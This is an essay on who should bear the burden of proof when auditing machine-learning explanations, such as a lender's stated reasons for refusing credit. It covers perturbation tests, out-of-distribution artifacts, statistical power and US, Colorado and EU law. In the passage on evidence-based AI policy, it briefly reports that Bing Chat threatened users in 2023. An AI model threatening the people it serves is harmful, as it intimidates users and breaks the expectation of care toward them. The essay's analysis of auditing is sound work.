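# Burden of proof in audits of AI explanations when perturbation tests are unreliable

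## What an explanation claims and how perturbation tests check it

Organisations that use machine-learning models to make decisions about people often have to explain those decisions. The explanation usually comes from software that reports which facts about the person drove the result. An audit of the explanation checks whether that report is true of the model, often with a perturbation test, in which the auditor removes or changes one of the facts, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. But the changed input may be unlike anything in the model's training data (an "out-of-distribution" input), and the output may then change for reasons that have little to do with how the model treats ordinary cases. Such a result is weaker evidence than it seems, so it matters who has the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses if they can't. The developer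 might have to show that the explanation is true, or the auditor might have to show that it is false.

### Feature attributions and the refused loan

Many explanations of this kind are feature attributions. A feature is one item of a model's input, such as a word, a pixel or an entry on a form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each feature, that divides up the credit or blame for a single prediction. People often keep only the top few features, without their numbers, and researchers call this set a rationale.

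Suppose a lender's model reads twenty entries from an application and returns a refusal score between 0 and 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.50, and one applicant scores 0.80. The lender tells her that her debt ratio (the share of her income that goes on debt payments) mattered and that her postcode did not. Both claims matter to her. She can change her debt ratio. Postcode can stand in for ethnicity, so a lender that used it would have a motive to hide this.

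The example resembles American law, which requires a creditor who refuses credit to send a notice of the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A notice that omits postcode therefore implies that postcode was not a principal reason. This is a weaker claim than the lender makes in the example, since a factor can influence a score without being a principal reason. The US consumer-finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule cut back other parts of Regulation B, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

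An attribution is a claim about the model, so it can be true that the model relied on debt ratio even if debt ratio predicts default poorly. An attribution also doesn't tell the applicant what would happen if she moved house, which would change her rent and perhaps her income along with her postcode. Sarpong and Commey count confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings. A convincing explanation can also be false. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, separates plausible rationales, which people find agreeable, from faithful ones, which identify what the model relied on. Reliance here means only that the output depends on the feature when the model runs on ordinary inputs.

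### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues also proposed two measures of faithfulness that are now standard. Write s(x) for the score that the model gives its original decision on input x. Then:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the named features removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named features kept)

Suppose the auditor blanks the applicant's debt ratio and her refusal score falls from 0.80 to 0.30. Comprehensiveness is the size of that drop, 0.50. The auditor then restores the debt ratio, blanks the other nineteen entries and gets 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.10, the drop from the original score. A high comprehensiveness supports the explanation because the score fell sharply without the feature. A low sufficiency also supports it, because the feature alone nearly reproduced the original score. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that removing the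 supposed reason for the refusal raised the refusal score.

DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each text by importance, deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn, and averaged the drops in probability. On e-SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, a ranking by the popular attribution method LIME scored 0.437 and a random ranking scored 0.081. LIME did far better than chance, but even random deletions lowered the model's confidence somewhat. These texts average sixteen words, so a random half of the words will usually include some that the model relies on. Part of the 0.081 may therefore reflect real reliance, and part may be the model's reaction to a sentence with missing words, but the score doesn't separate the two.

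### Two claims that need opposite evidence

The lender claims that the model relies on debt ratio and not on postcode. A large change in the score when the test alters debt ratio supports the first claim, while the second requires that the score stay the same when the test alters postcode.

High comprehensiveness for debt ratio is no evidence about whether the model uses postcode. A good sufficiency result doesn't rule out postcode either, even though the auditor blanked it along with everything else and the score stayed at 0.70. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has either a high debt ratio or a blacklisted postcode, and this applicant has both. Her debt ratio alone is enough for a refusal, so sufficiency is excellent, and blanking only her postcode changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem for a credit penalty that applies when either of two factors is adverse,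 where replacing one factor at a time attributes the penalty to neither. An auditor would find the postcode rule only by also testing applicants with low debt ratios. A claim that the model doesn't rely on a feature therefore has to specify which applicants it covers.

### Applicants who could not exist

To test the postcode claim, the auditor has to change the postcode. He can blank it, but every applicant in the training data had a postcode, so the model never learned what a blank means. He can swap in the postcode of another applicant at random. Each entry on the form is then ordinary, but the combination may be bizarre. For example, a farming village's postcode might appear with a city-centre rent and property value. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, where random swaps query the model about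 pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

A model's predictions for such inputs depend on how it extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch built an example with a known right answer. The outcome depended on one feature, x1, plus a little noise. A second feature, x2, had no influence on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 points. Where there was data, the forest was roughly right and its predictions hardly varied with x2. Random swaps moved points into regions without data, where the predictions did vary with x2, so x2 looked important even though it was irrelevant.

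On real data the distortion can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predicted Boston house prices with a linear regression that included interactions between features, and scored each feature by how much swapping its values raised the prediction error. The top feature was ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. When they restricted the swaps so that the rows stayed realistic, the score dropped to 0.72. Another way of restricting the swaps gave 54, which would lead to a quite different verdict on whether ZN matters. Part of the drop occurs because restricted swaps credit a feature only with information that the other features lack. But the unrestricted swaps also produced a long tail of extreme predictions, which the stricter method removed. When a related method, SHAP,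 was applied to the same regression, it used unrealistic versions of one house and got a predicted price of −1000, on a scale where the average house is 22.5. The distortion was much smaller for a random forest trained on the same data, so its size depends on the model as well as the perturbation.

Blanking inputs can push a model's output in a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain-scan classifier that outputs "tumor" on the intact image but "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible. Its errors lean systematically towards "healthy". *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes image models that seem to rely on the pattern of the mask and ignore what remains visible. Sridhar and colleagues also corrected similar skews in tabular medical data, where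 they had replaced missing entries with averages, and they report that the bias depends strongly on the share of features removed. This is a problem for sufficiency tests, because in the lender's case such a test blanks nineteen of the twenty entries, while a test of postcode blanks only one.

Tests that alter a model's internal states have the same weakness. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often shift those states away from their natural distribution. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) showed that an intervention that does this can produce the expected answer through a pathway that natural inputs never activate.

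### Reliance plus artifact

Let D be the measured effect, here the drop in the refusal score when the auditor perturbs the postcode. It has two parts:

D = R + A

R, the reliance, is the drop the auditor would see if postcode varied only among values that applicants like this one really have. A, the artifact, is the remainder, which arises because the perturbed application was unnatural. The equation is true by definition, but the auditor measures only D and must know A to find R. If D is 0.12, it could be that reliance is 0.12 and there is no artifact, that the model ignores postcode and the artifact is 0.12, or that reliance is 0.20 and the artifact is −0.08.

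A negative artifact is easy to overlook. Suppose postcode adds 0.10 to this applicant's score, and the model treats any blank entry as a warning sign and adds 0.10 for it. Blanking the postcode then removes 0.10 and adds 0.10 back, so D is zero and the model appears to ignore postcode. The brain-scan classifier leaned towards "healthy", but intuition is a poor guide to whether a credit model leans towards refusal or approval when an entry is blank, so auditors need to measure it.

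The direction of the artifact matters differently for the lender's two claims:

| Claim under test | Artifact inflates the effect | Artifact cancels the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on debt ratio | A false claim can pass | A true claim can fail |
| The model does not rely on postcode | A true claim can fail | A false claim can pass |

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual way of drawing this distinction. They argue that for a single trained model, there is no ambiguity about why confidence dropped: someone replaced the features, and this model responded. In their view, asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model. They are right about D, all of which is the model's own behaviour. But R concerns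 how the same model behaves on applications like those it was trained on, so its definition involves no other model.

Hase and colleagues object that unfamiliar inputs make an explanation reflect things other than what the model learned, which is what people expect it to show. Suppose a classifier learned the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces each word with a placeholder absent from the training data. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which comes largely from the designer's settings and the random starting weights because no data shaped it. The effect on test scores can be large. On a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, the comprehensiveness that a random search could reach was about 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for models that Hase and colleagues had trained on inputs with gaps. Because these are different models,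 the 24-point difference does not measure A in either.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by defining faithfulness to require both that an attribution predict the effects of interventions and that the model's training covered the states those interventions create. By that definition, blanking an entry that was never blank in training does not test faithfulness. The definition is clear, but it would leave an auditor unable to judge faithfulness in a model whose developer had not prepared it for the test.

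### Null hypotheses, errors and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor could presume that the model does not rely on postcode and look for evidence that it does. He could instead presume that it does and require evidence that postcode's effect is negligible, as in an equivalence test.

Whichever null hypothesis the auditor chooses, he can pass an explanation that is not faithful (false clearance) or fail one that is (false rejection). "Rejection" here means rejecting the explanation, whether or not the null hypothesis is that the explanation is faithful. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false.

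A test with low power will often find no significant effect even when the model relies on the feature being tested. Suppose postcode adds 0.05 to refusal scores on average, and the effect varies across applicants with a standard deviation of 0.20. The auditor presumes no reliance and accepts the customary 5 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting that presumption. With ten applicants, the power is about 12 per cent, so the test will miss the reliance roughly seven times in eight. If a lender then reports "no significant effect of postcode", that result mostly reflects the small sample. With 400 applicants, the power exceeds 99 per cent.

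Testing more applicants reduces the random noise but does not change A. If the model ignored postcode but the swap itself moved scores by 0.05, a test on 400 applicants would detect that shift just as reliably, and the auditor would fail a truthful lender with great confidence.

### When accepted measures disagree

There is a further difficulty, and it would remain if every artifact vanished. Shanklin and colleagues prove that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features and a score that never falls when a feature switches from absent to present. It compares three explanations on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the score changes that an attribution predicts and those that occur. Rescaled so that the full input scores 1, the results are:

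| Top two features in the explanation | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation does better on one of the two tests. Features 2 and 3 support the decision better by themselves than features 3 and 4 do, yet removing 3 and 4 does more damage than removing 2 and 3. This constructed example proves only that such reversals can happen, but Sarpong and Commey cite tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest on one metric often came last on another.

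Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures may all be correct, because a rationale can be read as more than one claim. "Debt ratio" can mean that the refusal depended on debt ratio, which comprehensiveness tests, or that debt ratio was enough for a refusal, which sufficiency tests. A list of attribution numbers is even more ambiguous, since a reader can take it as predicted score changes, a ranking, or a selection of the top few features.

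Their lending case shows how the choice can affect which reasons an applicant receives. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons for a refusal notice by Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could switch from an approved profile to the applicant's own values. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the full 4. If the entry for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not say that one-at-a-time replacement should decide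 instead, since that rule fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger the full penalty.

If the right measure depends on the claim, a developer who is allowed to choose the claim after seeing the scores has a good chance of finding one that its explanation passes. The auditor therefore has to fix the claim beforehand. For debt ratio, the lender's claim might be that replacing this applicant's debt ratio with that of someone who was only just approved lowers her refusal score by at least a stated amount. Comparing her with someone only just approved follows Shanklin and colleagues, who argue that a refusal notice should show where an application fell short of the standard for approval. For postcode, the claim might be that among refused applicants, including those with low debt ratios, replacing the postcode with another found among such applicants changes the score by less than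 a stated amount in either direction.

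## Choosing the null hypothesis decides who must prove the case

Once the auditor has fixed the lender's claim about postcode, he has to decide what he will conclude if the test leaves him unsure. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe two ways of setting up an audit, and they lead to opposite conclusions in that situation. They write g(f) for the amount by which a model f exceeds some limit, so the model complies if g(f) is zero or less. The auditor can presume compliance:

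H0: g(f) ≤ 0, H1: g(f) > 0

Or he can presume non-compliance:

J0: g(f) > 0, J1: g(f) ≤ 0

If the auditor takes H0 as the null hypothesis, the auditor has to prove a fault. If the auditor takes J0 instead, the model's provider has to prove that there is none. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it to the burden of proof.

Suppose the auditor decides that an average effect of up to 0.03 on the refusal score is negligible. Then g(f) is the size of the model's average reliance on postcode, minus 0.03. He tests 100 refused applicants and measures an average effect of 0.02. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.02, and the true average could easily be zero or 0.05. The auditor can't show that it is above 0.03 and the lender can't show that it is below, so the lender passes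 if the auditor presumed compliance and fails if he presumed non-compliance.

People can make this choice without noticing, because statistical software usually takes "the effect is zero" as the null hypothesis. The lender says debt ratio has an effect, so it has to prove its claim against that null hypothesis. It also says postcode has no effect, but there its claim is the null hypothesis, so the auditor has to disprove it. A lender that reports "significant" for debt ratio and "not significant" for postcode seems to have tested both claims in the same way, but it has offered proof only that debt ratio has an effect.

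The presumption also decides which side is disadvantaged when the perturbation is unreliable. Suppose swapping postcodes moves the score by 0.12. If the auditor presumes compliance, the auditor has to show that the movement isn't an artifact, and the lender can defend itself by pointing out that it might be. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the lender has to show that it is an artifact. Even if the measured effect were zero, the lender would still have to rule out an artifact that cancelled out the effect of real reliance on postcodes.

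### Reasons to withhold data and reasons to disclose it

Cen and Alur argue that the presumption affects how much evidence the auditor sees. If the auditor presumes compliance, he needs enough evidence to reject that presumption, so a provider that doesn't have to disclose anything does best to disclose little. If he presumes non-compliance, the provider wants him to have enough evidence to change his mind.

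The lender's case shows how strong these incentives can be. The figures below assume no artifact, a 5 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, and the same limit (0.03) and standard deviation (0.20) as before.

| Applicants' records the lender hands over | Presuming compliance: chance of catching a model whose true effect is 0.06 | Presuming non-compliance: chance of clearing a model with no effect |
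|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18% | 0% |
| 100 | 44% | 0% |
| 400 | 91% | 82% |
| 1,600 | over 99% | over 99% |

If the auditor presumes compliance, a lender whose model relies heavily on postcode has good reason to prefer the first row. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, even a compliant lender can't pass with 25 or 100 records, because the statistical uncertainty alone exceeds the limit, so it will want to hand over hundreds more.

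However, a provider that has to prove its case may disclose only the evidence that supports it. Suppose the true effect is just over the limit, so that each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing the model. A lender that ran the test on twenty separate samples and submitted only the best result would have a 64 per cent chance of passing. Cen and Alur list repeated testing among the limitations of their framework. A presumption of non-compliance therefore needs a further rule that the provider must report every test it ran.

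### New York's "statistically significant" audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them. Under the city's rules, the auditor should use records from when the tool was actually used, and enough of them for the audit to be "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't name a null hypothesis.

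This is a serious gap, because a statistically significant result can reject a null hypothesis but can't confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is fair, an employer who has to keep supplying records until the result is significant can only get there through a false positive. The requirement makes sense if the auditor presumes that the tool is biased. A significant result then means that the employer has shown the differences between groups to be within the limit, and an employer with a fair tool can get one by supplying enough records.

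Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 men and 16 of 100 women, and the auditor will accept a gap of five percentage points. The measured gap is four points, but its standard error is more than five, so the true gap could be over ten. The result isn't significant whether the auditor presumes fairness or bias, but his choice changes what he reports. If he presumes fairness, he reports that he found no significant bias, which an employer would much rather publish than the report he would write if he presumed bias, that the employer hasn't shown its tool to be fair.

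Other features of the rules make the ambiguity worse. They don't fix how far back the records must go, and an employer may leave out some periods if it discloses the omission. The rules also bar the auditor from inferring an applicant's race or sex from other information, so an employer that never asked for them may have thousands of applicants and few usable records. Cen and Alur conclude that if the null hypothesis is compliance, the law encourages employers to release as little historical data as they can. Where there are too few records, the auditor may use test data such as invented applications, but the results can vary greatly with how the auditor invents them. Invented applicants can also be as unrealistic as those created by randomly swapping postcodes.

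### Producing evidence and persuading the auditor

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, and the party that has it loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt.

The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different parties. In an American lawsuit over intentional job discrimination, an employee who has made a basic case can force the employer to produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision. But in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the employer need not persuade the court that this was its real reason. The employee still has to prove discrimination, for instance by showing that the stated reason was a pretext, so an employer can win without proving its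 explanation.

The choice between H0 and J0 settles who has to persuade. Withholding data is a failure of production, and an auditor with the authority to demand records can deal with it directly while still presuming compliance. For the lender's postcode claim, the two duties would have different effects on access:

| | If the lender has to produce evidence | If the lender has to persuade the auditor |
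|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The lender lets the auditor run the model, or gives him the weights, and he looks for reliance on postcode. | The lender decides how much to reveal, and its explanation fails if that is too little to rule out reliance. |
| Training data | The lender hands over the data, and the auditor works out which perturbed applications are unlike it. | The lender has to show that its own test used realistic applications. |
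| Retraining runs | The lender retrains the model to the auditor's specification and reports every result. | The lender chooses and pays for the runs, and has to show that their results apply to the model in use. |

These kinds of access are not equally useful. Cen and Alur note that the same training data or procedure can yield many models that behave differently, so only the trained model shows how this particular system behaves. They therefore argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model with inputs he chooses. This black-box access, which reveals neither weights nor data, would be enough to measure how far the score moves when the postcode changes. To judge whether the movement might be an artifact, the auditor would also need to know which of his altered applications were unlike the training data, and black-box access wouldn't tell him that. If the explanation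 is about the model's internal states, he will usually need the weights as well.

Retraining runs are the hardest to justify, so an auditor who can demand evidence should probably ask for them last. They are expensive and expose the training procedure, which Cen and Alur call arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial product. A retrained model is also a different model, as Hase and colleagues argued, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the model that refused the applicant.

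### Why developers might have to prove their claims

The main argument for placing the burden on developers is that they know more. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers write safety cases, as is done in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them. Buhl and colleagues think this is efficient where developers have much better information and expertise than regulators, partly because some of what developers know is tacit and would be hard to pass on even if the law required it. This is a reason to make developers persuade reviewers as well as produce evidence. For example, the lender's engineers may know that blank postcodes came mostly from one faulty branch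 system, which an auditor with a copy of the data might never work out.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for the most capable AI models, under which a firm could not sell a model until experiments had satisfied a regulator that it was safe. American regulators already approve aircraft and drugs this way. The proposal relies on the information gap between firms and the government.

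Developers also control the system. A lender that can't prove its postcode claim can remove postcode from the model's inputs, which makes the narrow claim true by construction, although other inputs may still stand in for postcode. It can also train the model on some applications with blank postcodes, so that blanking a postcode in a test no longer creates an unfamiliar input. The auditor can't make either change. If he has the burden of proof, he has to test the model as it is, however hard that is, and the developer has little reason to make it easier to test.

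Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating can make that evidence harder to gather. Companies disclose selectively. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for instance, Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on its cause. They also quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford research centre, who said that there "hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". But if auditors presume compliance and companies hold the data, nobody has to look for discrimination, so there will be little evidence of it whether or not it occurs.

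Casper and colleagues mostly propose a burden of production. They want governments to start with rules that bring information to light, and a regulator could still have to prove harm later under such rules. Bommasani and colleagues, whom they criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. A duty to hand over records doesn't seem highly committal, so the two groups may disagree less on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

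### Why they might not

The first objection is cost. Buhl and colleagues themselves say that safety cases work best when the risk is high and the rules cover a few developers who can afford them. They think frontier AI probably meets the last two conditions and may meet the first. Consumer lending, by contrast, includes thousands of banks and credit unions, and many small ones buy their models from vendors and have never seen the weights. A credit union that refuses 100 people a year would have no chance of passing the test in the table above, however honest its explanation. A vendor could do much of the work once for all its customers, but the postcode claim covers a particular lender's applicants, and a result from city lenders might not hold in a farming county.

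Larger lenders would also see faithful explanations fail. With 400 records, a model that ignores postcode would still fail 18 per cent of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Failures could also harm applicants, because a lender that has to withdraw a true explanation may give them a vaguer one.

The most serious objection is that some claims may be impossible to prove. *Certified Safe* lists two problems of this kind among its five main challenges: writing requirements that a firm can show it meets, and designing experiments that reliably show this. Suppose nobody can rule out that swapping postcodes produces an artifact of 0.05. Then the test cannot show that reliance is below 0.03, however many applicants it includes. The lender will always fail, as the auditor would have if the burden had been his, so the presumption alone decides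 the result.

How bad this is depends on whether the lender had to make the claim. It doesn't have to say that postcode did not matter, so it can stay silent if it can't prove it. But American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal. If they also had to prove those reasons faithful, and no available test could do so for a complex model, they would have to stop using the model. Some people would welcome this because it would push lenders towards models simple enough to explain by inspection. Others would object that a simpler model might predict default less well, and that its mistakes would harm applicants.

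Finally, requiring a party to persuade reviewers can reward good presentation. Buhl and colleagues report that critics think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners believe they do. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so reviewers may accept a weak one.

These objections apply mainly to the burden of persuasion. Handing over existing records takes time and money and may expose trade secrets, but it doesn't cause a faithful explanation to fail or require anyone to prove something unprovable. So there is a good case for requiring developers to produce evidence in almost every audit. The case for also requiring them to prove a claim is strongest when they chose to make it, have enough data, and could pass some feasible test if it were true.

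### Where the law puts the burden

As of December 2026, American credit law makes lenders state their reasons but doesn't make them prove in advance that the reasons are faithful. The official interpretation of Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to either of these. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant who thinks the reasons are false can sue, but as the plaintiff she normally has the burden of persuasion, and she starts without access to the model.

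This fits poorly with the purpose of the notices. Shanklin and colleagues cite legislative history in which Congress expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain themselves. The requirement to explain deters discrimination only if someone can detect a false explanation.

Recent changes have mostly made this harder. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the one on complex algorithms, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Shanklin and colleagues note that the same withdrawal also included a 2023 circular. That circular had told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms unless those reasons were specific and accurate. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", and the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), has advised lawyers on how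 to keep using such documents in court.

In April 2026 the bureau also gave up disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Disparate impact is a way of proving discrimination from statistics about results, without showing intent. Under the new rule, which had an effective date of 21 July 2026, someone who suspects that postcode stood in for ethnicity would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of their ethnicity. Whether the stated reasons are true therefore matters more than before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the act.

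Colorado asks more of insurers that use outside consumer data and algorithms. In the opening declaration of *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), the Colorado General Assembly said that these insurers should control for unfair discrimination or "otherwise demonstrate" that there is none. That sounds like a burden of persuasion, but the operative text is weaker. It requires the insurance commissioner to set out how an insurer may demonstrate "to the extent practicable" that it has tested for discrimination. An insurer could satisfy this by running a test and reporting the result, even if inconclusive.

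The duty to produce evidence is firmer. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which extended the rules for life insurers to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025, requires an insurer to keep an inventory of its models and descriptions of its testing. The insurer must also give the regulator any documents the regulator considers necessary to check compliance, even if a vendor built the model. An officer must sign a statement that the insurer complies, or the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem. People who receive an adverse decision must get the information they need "to take meaningful action". This comes close to requiring a useful explanation, but the regulation doesn't specify how an insurer would prove that an explanation is faithful.

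ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary of guidance that the state reissued on 10 June 2026, explains that Colorado had not yet adopted standards for quantitative testing, so insurers could leave descriptions of such testing out of their annual reports. Insurers therefore had to attest that they had a system for detecting discrimination before the state had defined what counted as detecting it. The material they produce goes only to the regulator. The statute treats it as a trade secret and bars its use in private lawsuits, so a refused policyholder who sues can't obtain it from the state, although the commissioner can use it in official proceedings.

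The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, links the duty to produce evidence more directly to the burden of persuasion, and it covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must still prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

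This reduces the reward for withholding data without making every developer prove its case from the start. A developer that cooperates keeps the benefit of the doubt, at least until the claimant shows that a defect is likely and too difficult to prove outright. The directive doesn't yet apply. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. It also covers only harms such as injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a hospital's diagnostic software gave a false explanation and a doctor injured a patient by relying on it, the patient might be able to use these presumptions. The applicant who lost a loan could not, because the directive doesn't allow claims for financial loss or discrimination alone.

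## Checking whether any test could tell reliance from artifact

An auditor whose test is inconclusive will usually want to test more applicants. This helps if the uncertainty comes from random variation between applicants, but not if the results would look the same whether or not the model relied on postcode. He can often tell which is the case before he runs the test.

### Error rates and the overlap between two models

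In the simplest case, only two models are possible. One ignores postcode, and the other relies on it in a way that the auditor can specify exactly. The test results follow the probability distribution P0 if he tests the first model and P1 if he tests the second. The total variation distance (TV) between P0 and P1 is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of results. If a large fall in the score has a probability of 0.2 under P0 and 0.5 under P1, and no other set of results has a bigger gap, then TV is 0.3. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

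However the auditor analyses the results, his two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV. To see why, suppose he presumes that the model ignores postcode, and rejects this presumption if the results fall in some set R. If the presumption is true, he makes an error with probability P0(R). If it is false, he makes an error when the results fall outside R, which has probability 1 − P1(R). The sum is:

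P0(R) + 1 − P1(R) = 1 − [P1(R) − P0(R)] ≥ 1 − TV

The last step holds because, by the definition of TV, the difference in brackets can't be larger than TV. Every way of analysing the results amounts to choosing some R, so no analysis can do better than the bound. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) also prove that the test that rejects the presumption whenever the results are at least as probable under P1 as under P0 achieves the bound.

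If TV is 0.3, the two error rates add up to at least 70 per cent, so an auditor who holds one at 5 per cent has to accept at least 65 per cent for the other. An auditor with ten applicants could easily be in this position. Suppose one model ignores postcode and another relies on it, and swapping postcodes moves individual scores in both with a standard deviation of 0.20. The movements average zero in the first model, where they are artifacts, and 0.05 in the second because of its reliance on postcode. If the movements follow a bell curve, TV is 0.31 with ten applicants, and the best test at the 5 per cent level would miss the reliance about 80 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 65 per cent minimum. TV rises to 0.79 with 100 applicants and 0.99 with 400, when the auditor can keep both error rates low.

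### When more data cannot help

Those figures depend on the artifacts cancelling out. If the artifacts also average 0.05 in the model that ignores postcode, both models produce the same distribution of results, so TV is 0 however many applicants the auditor tests.

When TV is 0, every set of results is as probable under one model as under the other. If the auditor limits his risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption to 5 per cent, he will also reject it only 5 per cent of the time when it is false. The presumed side therefore wins about 95 per cent of the time whether or not it is right, so the choice of null hypothesis largely decides the verdict, and chance decides the rest. If the auditor thought before the test that there was a 70 per cent chance that the model used postcode, he should still think so afterwards, whatever the results.

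As in the earlier example with 400 applicants, an ordinary test would detect the shift of 0.05 almost every time, whether reliance or an artifact caused it, so its two error rates would still add up to 100 per cent. To cut false rejections to 5 per cent, the auditor would have to allow for an artifact of 0.05, and the test would then rarely detect reliance.

In a real audit, many more than two models are possible. A 5 per cent limit must hold for every model the presumption covers, including the one most like those the auditor wants to catch. A single pair of models with identical results therefore prevents any test from guaranteeing low rates of both errors. The auditor can change the test so that the pair gives different results, or find evidence that rules out one of the two models. Mathematicians have proved several impossibility results by constructing such pairs, and in each case it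 matters whether the auditor can rule the pair out.

### Inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what someone can infer about a model from its attributions alone. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions for a prediction add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a baseline set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

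A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender's model uses only debt ratio, the baseline applicants have debt ratios spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the applicant's is 50 per cent. Consider three possible models:

| Model | Score below 40% | Score from 40% to 60% | Score above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rising | 0.50 | Rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.70 |
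| Falling | 0.70 | Falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three models give this applicant a score of 0.60, and all three average 0.60 over the baseline. Any complete and linear method will therefore give debt ratio an attribution of zero. Yet if she cut her debt ratio to 40 per cent, her refusal score would stay the same under the flat model, fall by 0.10 under the rising one and increase by 0.10 under the falling one, so someone who saw only the attribution couldn't tell her whether cutting it would help.

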